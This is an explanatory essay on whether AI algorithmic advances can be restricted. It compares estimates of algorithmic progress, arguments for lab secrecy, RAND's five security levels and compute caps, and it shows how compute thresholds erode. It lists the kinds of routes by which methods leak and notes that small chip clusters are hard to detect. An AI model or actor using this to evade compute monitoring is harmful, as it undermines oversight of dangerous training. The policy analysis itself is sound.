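# Can algorithmic advances in AI be restricted? Open research, secrecy and compute controls

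## What an algorithmic advance is, and what restricting one would mean

An algorithmic advance in artificial intelligence (AI) is a new technique or design know-how that lets an AI system reach the same performance with fewer resources, or do more with the same amount. The United States already restricts exports of the chips that AI developers need. It is less clear whether anyone can restrict the methods too, because a method is information that a researcher can pass on in a paper, a file of code or a conversation.

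The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists compute, data and methods as three inputs to AI progress. Compute is the computing power developers use to train or run a model. They usually count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Training a leading language model of 2024 took around 10^25 FLOP, and the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. Data is the text, images and other material from which a model learns, including material that other models have generated. Methods have no natural unit like the FLOP, which makes them hard to measure and regulate.

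*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, sorts methods by the stage at which they help. In pre-training, the long first stage, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or word piece) across a huge body of text. The best-known advance here is the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that most language models now use. Its core operation, attention, compares each token with others and mixes in their information. Post-training then turns the raw predictor into a usable model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for instance, people compare a model's answers, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they preferred. Other methods help only once a model is in use. Quantization, for example, stores the model's numbers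 at lower precision, so the model needs less memory and costs less to run.

A trained model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, are a product of methods, not a method. A raw dataset is not a method either. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the same distinction.

### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

Comparing a new network design with a new way of prompting a model requires a common unit. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) measures post-training methods by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to bring the same improvement. Using published results, the paper estimates that most of the methods it surveyed were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Fine-tuning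 a model to use such a method typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a formal version. Take an old method A and a new method A′. If A′ with compute C/f(C) performs as well as A with compute C, then f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain. They write it as a function of C because some advances are worth more in large training runs than in small ones. Effective compute follows directly:

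$$\text{effective compute} = \text{compute-equivalent gain} \times \text{physical training compute}$$

Suppose a method has a gain of 4. A developer can use it on 10^25 FLOP to get the performance that the old method would have reached with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, or can match the old method's performance with a quarter of the compute. A rich laboratory will usually take the extra performance, while a developer with few chips or under a legal limit on compute will care more about needing less compute.

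The measure has limitations. Gains from separate improvements do not simply multiply. When Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues combined improvements they had tested one at a time, they measured a 7.9-fold gain over an older type of network, whereas multiplying the individual gains predicted 21.7-fold. A count of operations also misses methods that make chips work faster without reducing that count, such as FlashAttention, a way of computing attention with less traffic to and from a chip's memory. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, tried to estimate how much this omission matters using a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. In the contest, such speed-ups contributed a factor of only about 1.1 between 2024 and 2026. But the contest's starting point already included FlashAttention and similar methods, so speed-ups of this kind may well have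 mattered much more in earlier years.

### How fast methods improve

The standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula for the loss L, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N_{\text{eff}}^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\beta}}$$

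N is the number of parameters (also called weights), D is the amount of training data, and the remaining letters are constants. The formula represents progress as growth in "effective" N and "effective" D. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues assume that both grow exponentially over time, so that a model of fixed size, trained on a fixed amount of text, does better in 2022 than in 2015. They then estimate the growth rate by fitting the formula to the data. They find that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is a threefold fall each year. The uncertainty interval for the halving time runs from 2 to 22 months, which corresponds to a yearly fall by a factor of between 64 and 1.5.

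If the central estimate held from 2014 to 2023, better methods would have been worth about a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while physical compute grew roughly a millionfold. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues warn against relying on that extrapolation because their data show no gain even half that large.

A deeper problem with the formula is that it assumes all developers have equally good methods on any given date, which is plainly false. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, worked out how this can bias estimates of progress. Laboratories decide how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work. If those with better methods use less data, the fitted formula attributes too little improvement to data and too much to the passage of time, so it overestimates progress. If those with better methods also have the largest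 datasets, it underestimates progress.

Theory alone is not enough to determine which of these happens, but Whitfill offers one piece of evidence. The exponent β was about 0.37 in controlled experiments, while Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated about 0.04. Their estimate of the rate of progress is a yearly coefficient divided by β, so it could be nine times too high. Because the factor of nine applies to the exponent of growth rather than the yearly multiple, a threefold gain each year would shrink to about 13%. Whitfill offers this only as a first pass, and the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Still, Anson Ho, writing in February 2026 for the research group Epoch AI, called the criticism of his own paper "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

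Studies of more recent models have produced higher estimates. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single capability scale by combining 38 tests, then estimated how the compute needed for a fixed score fell over time. Their central estimate is that it fell sixfold a year. This depends heavily on how steeply capability rises with compute, which they could measure in only three generations of Meta's Llama models. Depending on the generation used, the estimate ranges from a factor of 1, meaning no progress, to a factor of 50.

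*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), estimates how fast the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. MIRI is a Berkeley group whose researchers have proposed an international agreement against large training runs. For each capability level, Scher drew a line through the models of 2023 to 2025 that set a new record for reaching it with the least training compute. The median line falls 16-fold a year, and a weighted average of the lines gives about 60-fold. Scher expected a 20-fold fall the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Such lines often rest on a handful of models, which can make the estimates unreliable. Epoch AI points out that the method gives 30,000-fold a year at one capability level, which is implausible.

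Much of the difference between 3 and 60 comes from what each study counts. The 2024 estimate covers only pre-training and stops before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. On some tests those models were as big an improvement as the transformer, according to a piece by Ho and Arden Berg listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. Scher's figure includes post-training and models that learned from the outputs of stronger ones, a practice called distillation. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models. All of these estimates, including the one in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, count better data as progress in methods. The catch-up figure is the relevant one for estimating how soon a capability will spread to people with fewer chips. It is a poor guide to how quickly the leading laboratories would advance on a fixed stock of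 chips, because they have no stronger model to copy from.

Several other approaches land near the low end:

- Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models and separated methods that the whole field shares from the advantages of particular companies. The shared part alone was worth a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or between three and four a year.
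- *The Price of Progress* (2025) looks at the price of running models at a given level of performance. It fell five- to tenfold a year, of which better methods explain about threefold.
- Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, guessed about fourfold in 2025, a figure that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* sets beside two of the others.

The agreement is weaker than it looks, because one of these figures measures the cost of running models and another is an insider's guess. The rate may also depend on the size of the training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an estimate of 1.5-fold a year for small runs and 2.5-fold for the largest.

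Ho's own best guess in the Epoch AI piece, counting all stages of training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. He adds that his guess might change from day to day. The wide interval is probably a fair reading of the evidence, and it matters a good deal for policy. If a capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today and a law forbids training runs above 10^24, better methods would have to cut the compute needed a hundredfold before anyone could train it legally. That would take a little over four years at threefold a year, two years at tenfold, and less than fourteen months at sixtyfold. If progress is only 13% a year, it would take almost four decades.

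### What can be open or closed

A developer can publish an advance in one form and withhold it in another. The idea alone may fit in a few sentences. Participants in RAND's workshop told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues that an idea as important as attention could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A paper adds evidence that the idea works, though it may omit the settings that made it work. Code lets others run the method. Weights let others run and adapt the finished model and can reveal some of the methods behind it, but they do not show how to make the next model. The dataset can be released or withheld separately. A full training recipe includes the code, the data, the way the developers filtered the data, and every setting they used.

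Having one of these pieces rarely means having the rest. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) points out that an outsider who gets only the weights, only the code or only the dataset cannot rebuild the model, or even check that the published weights came from the training procedure described. Even with complete disclosure, a second training run may not produce exactly the same weights.

Public debate often blurs the distinction between open weights and open-source AI. A model has open weights if anyone can download its parameters. Open-source AI has a stricter definition, which the Open Source Initiative, the body that maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, published in October 2024. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system. To make that possible, the developer must release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system,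 and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) notes that the data itself can stay private. Some members of Debian, a long-running free software project, find that too lax. A few developers release more than the definition requires. The research institute Ai2 released its Olmo 3 models with the full training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and training logs, according to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*.

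A rival that obtains a model's weights can run the model that day, while a rival that learns a training method can use it to improve every model it trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use human feedback as their example. Someone who had stolen that technique before its publication would have had no new model, but could have made each later one far more usable. The thief would still have needed chips, data and engineers, so the same leak can help one recipient a great deal and another very little.

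### Four kinds of restriction, three aims

People who argue about restricting AI methods may have different measures in mind. The mildest is a company's own secrecy. A developer stops publishing, limits what each employee knows, and perhaps adopts one of the five levels of protection that RAND describes. This binds only the company's staff and contractors, so a competitor who finds the same method independently can use or publish it.

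State secrecy and export controls enforce non-disclosure by law. A government may classify a method, or require a licence before anyone shares it with foreigners. The developer can normally keep using the method at home.

A ban on research goes further, because it forbids the work that would produce the method. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), also from MIRI, considers restrictions on research that raises general AI capabilities and on research into training one model across many scattered groups of chips. Enforcement might involve tracking researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work.

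Finally, a government can leave methods unrestricted and limit compute. A compute cap is a legal limit on the operations or hardware that an actor may use. Under a cap, anyone may know a method and write about it, but nobody may apply it above a certain scale. Barnett treats the cap and the research ban as separate tools that depend on each other. Better methods keep lowering the compute that a dangerous model requires, so the cap has to fall too. If a single consumer graphics chip were ever enough, control through compute would probably fail entirely. Barnett thinks governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would likely need some limits on research as well.

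Which of these makes sense depends on the purpose. If a company or country wants to keep a lead over a rival, a secret has to last only until the leader has moved on to something better. A leak to a hobbyist hardly matters, but the rival's resources do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models came close to leading American ones on several tests with reportedly a tenth of the compute, at least partly through better methods.

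Keeping a dangerous capability from people who would misuse it is harder, because the restriction has to hold against all of them for as long as the capability stays dangerous. Methods for post-training and for running models are difficult to restrict, since they cost little and a small team can apply them to a model whose weights are already public.

Others want to slow the whole field. Secrecy may not achieve this even if nothing leaks, because the laboratory that holds the secret keeps using it. A research ban or a compute cap also restricts the leader, but a state that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals, so Barnett's plan has states verify one another's compliance.

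## The case for keeping methods secret

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most forceful public case for secrecy. He thought that within a few years companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work people do, and that it would decide which country was strongest militarily. American labs were ahead, but he thought they were about to give away their lead because they guarded their methods no better than an ordinary software start-up guards its code.

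### Aschenbrenner's argument

His first premise is that methods matter about as much as chips. He put the yearly gain in compute efficiency at about half an order of magnitude, or roughly threefold, and expected further gains from post-training. He thought American labs would be years ahead if they kept their methods secret, and that this advantage could be worth a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. At half an order of magnitude a year, a tenfold advantage corresponds to a two-year lead and a hundredfold one to a four-year lead. He estimated that US export controls on chips made compute perhaps three times as expensive for Chinese labs, an effect that one year's worth of leaked methods would cancel out.

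He also thought timing was critical, because methods needed strong protection years before weights did. Developers were running short of text to train on, so he expected that enlarging existing models would stop working. Labs were looking for a new approach based on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and synthetic data (training material that models generate), and he thought developers without it would stop making progress. Stolen weights from GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model, would soon be outdated, but a thief could use the new methods in every later training run.

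Until about 2022, labs published nearly everything, and everyone started from similar methods. By 2024 the leaders had largely stopped publishing, and Aschenbrenner believed that universities contributed little. He therefore expected the leaders to pull far ahead unless their methods leaked. He thought this could happen easily because thousands of employees could see the important secrets, labs barely checked their backgrounds, and people talked about their work at parties.

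He did think the secrets could be protected. Trading firms such as Jane Street keep their strategies secret, even though an employee could give them away in an hour's conversation. At an AI lab, probably only a few dozen people need the details of any one breakthrough, and a lab can vet and monitor that many. Keeping out a determined foreign state would take government help, with security clearances and research confined to secure facilities. Protecting a lead also matters for safety, because a country one or two years ahead could spend an extra six months making its most advanced systems safe, while a country only one or two months ahead could not.

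Aschenbrenner cites the atomic bomb as a precedent. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard pressed Enrico Fermi to withhold his measurements of how graphite absorbs neutrons, and Fermi reluctantly agreed. A German physicist then got the same measurement wrong. With no published figure to correct the error, the German project turned to heavy water, a choice that Aschenbrenner says doomed it. The example is a little awkward for his case, though, because without the German error, secrecy would only have delayed the project.

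The argument's weakest assumption is that secrecy can give a lead of years. If methods improved by only 13% a year, the low figure implied by Whitfill's criticism, a tenfold advantage would take almost 19 years to build. Even if methods improved threefold a year, the lead would last only if rivals could not find the same methods themselves, and they have sometimes found them within months. The premise about universities is also doubtful, since FlashAttention came from one.

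### Openness and the time for safety

Aschenbrenner was writing about countries. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier asked whether the world would be better off if AI developers in general promptly released their code and published their methods. He separately examined how openness affects the speed of progress and the gap between competitors.

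Bostrom found that openness could either speed up or slow down AI progress. Publishing a method lets more people use it and saves them from duplicating each other's work, but companies may invest less in research if they cannot profit from it exclusively. His best guess is that a developer who chooses to be more open speeds up progress, especially in theoretical work. The effect of a rule that pushed everyone towards openness is unclear. Faster progress would leave less time to learn how to control advanced AI, but he considers this a fairly weak argument against openness, because a little more openness would change the pace only modestly.

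He gives much more weight to the distance between competitors. If everyone has the same methods, developers differ only in compute and data, so more of them end up close to the front. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to design and test once the rest of the system works. A team with a twelve-month lead can do this work and still be six months ahead, but a team with a two-month lead would finish four months behind its nearest rival if that rival skipped it. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. Having more teams near the front also makes it more likely that at least one of them will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

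Bostrom did not conclude that developers should keep everything secret. Openness makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, and it lets outsiders look for dangers that developers have missed. He thought sharing safety techniques was plainly good as long as it gave away little else. He also raised the possibility that developers could publish openly at first and become secretive near the critical stage. Methods published long before that stage would have spread by then anyway, so publishing them does little harm. But a developer who can stop publishing at any time has not really committed to sharing the benefits.

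A leader can use its lead to be cautious, but neither argument guarantees that it will. The pressure to hurry also depends on who else knows the method. If three American labs know it and Chinese labs do not, the United States has a lead, but each American lab still has two close rivals and the same reason to hurry.

### What makes a method valuable and hard to keep

In a July 2026 RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues agree with Aschenbrenner that a stolen method can be worth more than stolen weights, because it helps with every later model. They add that a thief can adapt the method to different chips, and that a thief without the chips or engineers to use it could still sell it to someone who has them.

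Four properties decide how well an organisation can keep a method secret:

- **Complexity.** One person can memorise a trick that takes a few sentences to explain. A training pipeline with tens of thousands of lines of code is much harder to carry off.
- **Access.** Some methods stay within a small team, but others are useless unless many engineers can apply them.
- **Medium.** A method may exist in code, in documents, in slides for managers and in people's heads, often all at once, and each needs a different kind of protection.
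- **Observability.** Outsiders can sometimes infer a method from a product. The idea of a reasoning model was easy to notice once people could use one, while a subtle change to training may leave no visible sign.

How much a rival would want the method also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how easily the method carries over to other models, chips or tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable before something better replaces it or someone else discovers it. A short shelf life weakens the case for expensive protection, but shelf life is hard to predict.

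Complicated methods are harder to steal, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between a method's complexity and its value. Attention, for example, is valuable but simple. All the methods the researchers describe in detail, including FlashAttention, come from published papers, so we can learn little from their examples about what labs are hiding now.

The evidence comes mainly from a May 2025 workshop with 20 experts, half of whom took part remotely in their own time, along with interviews and a review of published work. The resulting list has 44 routes by which a method could be stolen or leaked, 38 of them from an earlier RAND study of model weights. The routes include break-ins to computer systems, pressure on employees, eavesdropping and compromised suppliers. The experts worried most about people, including staff who reveal something by accident. They judged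 that even amateurs could exploit some of the routes, mostly because of defenders' carelessness.

Most of the participants were security specialists, and only one was listed as an expert in AI research. The panel was therefore reasonably qualified to judge how a method might leak, but less qualified to judge how much the precautions would slow researchers down.

RAND's researchers take no position on which methods should be secret. They describe the protection a method would need against a given attacker, and leave each organisation to decide whether that protection is worthwhile. They call it "highly contested" whether the spread of methods that improve AI in general helps or harms society.

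### Five levels of protection

Each of the five levels includes everything in the levels below it and has a particular strength of attacker in mind.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with up to $1,000 and a few days | Secure logins, encryption, monitoring of important computers |
| 2 | One skilled person with up to $10,000 and several weeks | Need-to-know sharing, security training, exit procedures |
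| 3 | Ten professionals with up to $1 million and several months, or an insider | Formal compartments, staff screening, no personal devices for AI research |
| 4 | A hundred specialists with up to $10 million, a year and a state's support | Separate encryption for each compartment, travel rules, review of publications |
| 5 | A thousand specialists with up to $1 billion, several years and a state's support | Isolated buildings, security clearances, no remote work on protected methods |

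Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine a company with a training recipe that saves a great deal of compute. Dr. Chen, who works on another team choosing training data, needs to know how well the recipe works with different data mixtures.

With no special protection, an employee asks a colleague for another team's recipe, and the colleague pastes all of it into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. She saves a copy on her laptop. At level 1, the company's systems are reasonably secure and record the exchange, but she can still read all of the other team's files. So can any other employee, or anyone who steals an employee's password.

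At level 2, her manager asks the head of the other team, who sends a summary of how the recipe behaves with different data but leaves out the recipe itself. This depends on managers using good judgement. At level 3, each project has a codeword and its own confidentiality agreement. Someone cleared for the recipe writes a summary without the sensitive details and sends it through a monitored channel. The system also raises an alert because the two projects have never exchanged anything.

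At level 4, two people must approve the request, and the summary carries a hidden mark that would identify Dr. Chen's copy if it leaked. Anything she writes using the summary is subject to the same restrictions. The other team's files have separate encryption keys, so even someone with full control of her team's computers could not read them. The company also limits staff's foreign travel, requires them to report certain relationships and allows remote work only from approved places. It bans AI coding assistants that run on outside servers.

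At level 5, Dr. Chen does not know who works on the recipe. She sends her question through administrators who have no access to the technical content. Two researchers in a separate, shielded building prepare the answer, a security officer checks it, and two people carry it back by hand. Staff may have to live on site. Access to some methods is limited to people with clearance from a single country, which would be a serious problem for labs that recruit worldwide. A company would need years, and probably a government's help, to prepare for this.

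### From publishing to withholding

In 2017, researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu still regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online, according to Bostrom. OpenAI, whose name refers to openness, was then a little over a year old.

OpenAI provided an early example of withholding AI work for safety reasons. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November. OpenAI also withheld the training code and dataset at the launch, but it published a paper describing the model's design, so it mainly held back a finished product.

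OpenAI also withheld the method when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The technical report gave test results but left out the model's size and architecture, the training compute, the data and the training method. OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons but did not say how much each had influenced the decision.

Google DeepMind reportedly restricted publication for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had toughened its internal review of papers and introduced a six-month embargo on some strategically important work on generative AI. According to Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, the aim was to stop competitors from benefiting, and researchers also found it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in Google's products. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing. The Financial Times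 based its account on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, the chief executive of Iris.ai, doubted that DeepMind would release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, so readily under the new rules.

OpenAI was meanwhile restricting what its own staff could see. The Decoder, drawing on the Financial Times, describes a practice called "information tenting", in which employees can work only on projects they are cleared for. While OpenAI was developing o1, its first reasoning model, only people with access could discuss it with those working on it. This looks much like the compartments at RAND's third level.

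OpenAI's tightening of internal security reportedly accelerated after DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft*, 2025). DeepSeek was accused of training that model on ChatGPT's outputs. Compartmentalizing information within OpenAI would not have prevented this, since anyone with an account can collect outputs. OpenAI said it was not responding to any particular breach (City AM, *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*).

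By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had also sought significant control over what outside evaluators of their models could publish, out of concern for trade secrets, according to a Reuters report covered by Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*.

Commercial and safety motives would both lead a lab to hide a powerful new training method, so outsiders cannot easily tell which motive is behind the secrecy. A company protecting its business also has reason to hide a product's flaws or an evaluator's unwelcome findings, while one worried about dangerous AI should want such findings published and should share its safety techniques with competitors, as Bostrom recommended. By that standard, the reported changes at DeepMind and the disputes with evaluators look mainly commercial.

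The safety worries may still be sincere. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who saw a fast-growing gap between AI's power and people's ability to control it. That gap is primarily a reason to withhold a model. It also becomes a reason to withhold the method when others have the chips and skill to build a similar model with it.

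### What secrecy costs the research

The main objection is that compartments slow down the research they protect. Dr. Chen gets an answer to her question at every level, but from level 2 onwards she can't see the rest of the recipe, so she might miss something that neither team thought to ask about. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and expect little burden at levels 1 and 2, noticeable constraints at level 3 and a different way of working at levels 4 and 5. They say the level 5 rule against working in more than one top compartment is especially difficult, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

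The study's experts disagreed sharply about whether the stricter measures were worthwhile. Both sides generally accepted that the threat was real and that strong security would be expensive, but they disagreed about whether a particular organisation's secrets were valuable enough to justify the expense. The study does not measure how much any level of security would slow research.

Aschenbrenner replies that individual companies weigh the tradeoff between security and speed badly. A 10% slowdown might hurt one lab against its rivals, so none wants to go first, but the country would gain if all of them accepted it. He would rather the United States advanced at 90% of full speed and kept its lead than lost all of it to theft. He also argues that labs should tighten security gradually, because a government that panics later would impose much more disruptive measures.

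The 10% is only an illustration, and the conclusion is sensitive to it. If methods improve threefold a year at full speed, then over two years an unhindered lab becomes 9 times as efficient, a lab working at 90% speed about 7 times, and a lab working at half speed 3 times. A rival that steals nothing but doubles its efficiency each year through its own work becomes 4 times as efficient. The lab at 90% speed extends its lead over this rival, while the lab at half speed sees its lead shrink. Secrecy is therefore worthwhile only if the leader, slowed by its own precautions, still improves faster than rivals can without its secrets. Aschenbrenner does not address this condition, because he compares 90% speed with a case in which rivals steal everything at once.

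Secrecy may also make it harder to recruit researchers. Bostrom pointed out that researchers like employers who let them publish, because publications build their reputations. Nolan reports figures from the data company Zeki showing that DeepMind's hires in research and advanced engineering fell from about twelve for every departure in the second quarter of 2023 to about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's researchers think stricter publication rules may have contributed, but the evidence is thin. Current and former staff also mentioned better pay elsewhere, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public, and 14% of those who left went to OpenAI, which is not known for letting researchers publish freely.

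Researchers who leave a lab may still know some of its methods. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list former employees among the risks that attackers at every level can exploit, so a lab whose secrecy drives researchers away may expose some of the methods it wants to protect.

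## The case for controlling compute, with or without limits on research

A researcher who leaves a lab can take its methods but not its chips. Many writers on AI policy conclude for this reason that compute is the input to AI that governments can best control. They disagree about what to do as better methods let each chip do more. Some would control only compute. Others expect limits on compute to become ineffective within a few years unless governments limit research too.

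### Why chips are easier to govern than methods

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the standard account of why compute is governable. Its 19 authors came from OpenAI and a range of universities and institutes. The paper lists four properties that make AI chips governable, none of which a published method has.

The first argument for controlling compute is that large training runs are easier to detect than algorithmic changes. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips in a large data centre that draws a great deal of power, so outsiders can find the site. Someone can adopt an algorithmic advance by reading a paper and changing a few lines of code, which an inspector could not see.

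Chips are also excludable, meaning that if a government blocks a sale, the buyer goes without. But any number of people can use a published method at once, and nobody can take it back from those who have read it.

Compute can also be quantified. Officials can count chips, look up their speed and work out how much training they allow, whereas algorithmic methods have no comparable unit of measurement.

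Finally, a handful of companies dominate the AI chip supply chain. The American company Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the advanced processors inside them. A state that wants to track new chips can therefore start with very few firms, whereas a new method can come from any university, company or hobbyist with a modest computer.

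These properties let a government see who is training large models, influence who gets the chips, and enforce rules against reckless projects. It might keep an international register of chips, for example, or require cloud companies to report large training runs. Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these measures would be desirable, and they recommend leaving small-scale computing alone to protect privacy. They also list algorithmic progress among the main limits of the approach, because rules about chips control AI only as long as dangerous models need many chips.

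### Controlling compute and leaving methods alone

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2025), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that cheaper training usually doesn't erode the advantage of owning more chips. Training gets cheaper very quickly. The cost of training a system to classify 93% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test, correctly fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Better chips and better methods both contribute to such falls, and both have two effects.

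Under the access effect, more people can afford to train a model with a given capability. Under the performance effect, everyone can train a better model than before with the same budget. This includes those with the largest budgets, so their models improve while others reach the level those models had before.

Suppose a frontier lab can use 10^26 FLOP for a training run, a mid-sized company 10^24 and a university group 10^22. A new capability takes 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. Better methods then cut the compute it needs tenfold each year, and everyone learns them at once.

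| Year | FLOP needed for the capability | Lab's effective compute | Company's effective compute | University group's effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^24 | 10^22 |
| 2 | 10^24 | 10^28 | 10^26 | 10^24 |
| 4 | 10^22 | 10^30 | 10^28 | 10^26 |

The lab has the capability from the start, the company gets it after two years, and the university group gets it after four. By then the lab has 10,000 times the effective compute it had when it first reached the capability, and still has 100 times as much as the company.

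This head start is the main reason to think controlling compute could be enough. A government that watches the few largest clusters will usually learn of a dangerous capability before most people can reproduce it. It can use that time to prepare, for instance by requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders. The lab's stronger models may also help with defence, for example by detecting cyberattacks by weaker models.

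Faster progress in methods does not change the ratio between the developers, but it shortens the head start. Even someone who would never restrict research therefore has a reason to care how fast methods improve.

The model behind the example is deliberately simple, holding each developer's compute constant and giving everyone the same methods. In practice, the largest developers have increased their spending faster than others and have kept some methods to themselves, and both lengthen their head start. Publishing an AI model's weights can eliminate that head start. Pilz and colleagues therefore want developers of advanced models to share weights only with responsible researchers, even if methods are left unrestricted.

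A compute cap that applies to everyone also removes the head start. If a law held all three developers to 10^24 FLOP, the lab and the company would be even. The argument therefore supports supervising the largest developers or denying chips to particular actors, but it only weakly supports a uniform cap.

### When a head start is not enough

Some dangers depend on how capable a model is in absolute terms, not on how far it trails the lab's best. If a certain level of capability is enough to let one person kill very large numbers of people, the university group in the example reaches that level in year four, however good the lab's models have become. The lab's lead then helps only if a stronger model can defend against a weaker one, which may not always be possible. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable model for predicting the behaviour of proteins might fail to find a cure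 for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker one.

The argument also fails if no one can control models above some level. The leader could hardly use such a model for defence, and if it held back out of caution, its lead would shrink while the ability to build one kept spreading. Other defences might work but have unacceptable side effects, as when protecting people from manipulation by AI means monitoring their private messages.

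The developers with the most compute may not be the first to build a dangerous model. DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3 in the same year. A government that watched only the largest clusters would miss a dangerous model of that size. In some tasks, extra performance also stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and more compute has improved them very little since. If a dangerous capability has a similar ceiling, followers catch up with the leader completely.

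For these cases, Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments may need ways to stop dangerous models from being developed or spread, and they mention moratoria on specific areas of research. This concedes a lot to those who would restrict research now. The two sides disagree mostly about how likely these cases are and how much warning governments would get.

### How a compute threshold decays

Barnett (*The Closing Window*) thinks the warning would come too late. He is concerned about models that could cause a catastrophe themselves or help to build others that could. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Copies are easy to make, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone. Barnett therefore counts it as a failure if even the leader has a dangerous model, and he thinks governments have to prevent the training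 itself.

A legal threshold on training compute can do this only for a while. If methods improve by a factor g each year, the time until a run of C₁ FLOP matches what C₀ FLOP achieves today is

$$t = \frac{\log(C_0/C_1)}{\log g}$$

A government might cap training at 10^25 FLOP because it considers it too dangerous to build anything more capable than that much compute can produce today. If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, 10^24 FLOP will be enough to reach the same capability after about 2.1 years. If it improves tenfold a year, that will take one year. To maintain the same limit on capability, the government would have to cut its cap to a tenth of the original by then, and to a hundredth after twice that time.

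Lowering the cap works only as long as inspectors can find the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24. The treaty would also require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip common in data centres, to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

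The treaty proposal sets the number at 16 partly because smaller clusters are so hard to find. Intelligence services can probably locate a site with 10,000 such chips, but finding sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. The proposal estimates that 16 H100s running at half their top speed would need about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, which makes secret training impractical. The next table shows how long the same 16 chips would need, if methods kept improving, to match what 10^24 FLOP achieves on the day the treaty takes effect.

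| Years after the treaty takes effect | Methods improve threefold a year | Methods improve tenfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 1 | 8 months | 10 weeks |
| 2 | 12 weeks | 1 week |
| 3 | 4 weeks | 18 hours |

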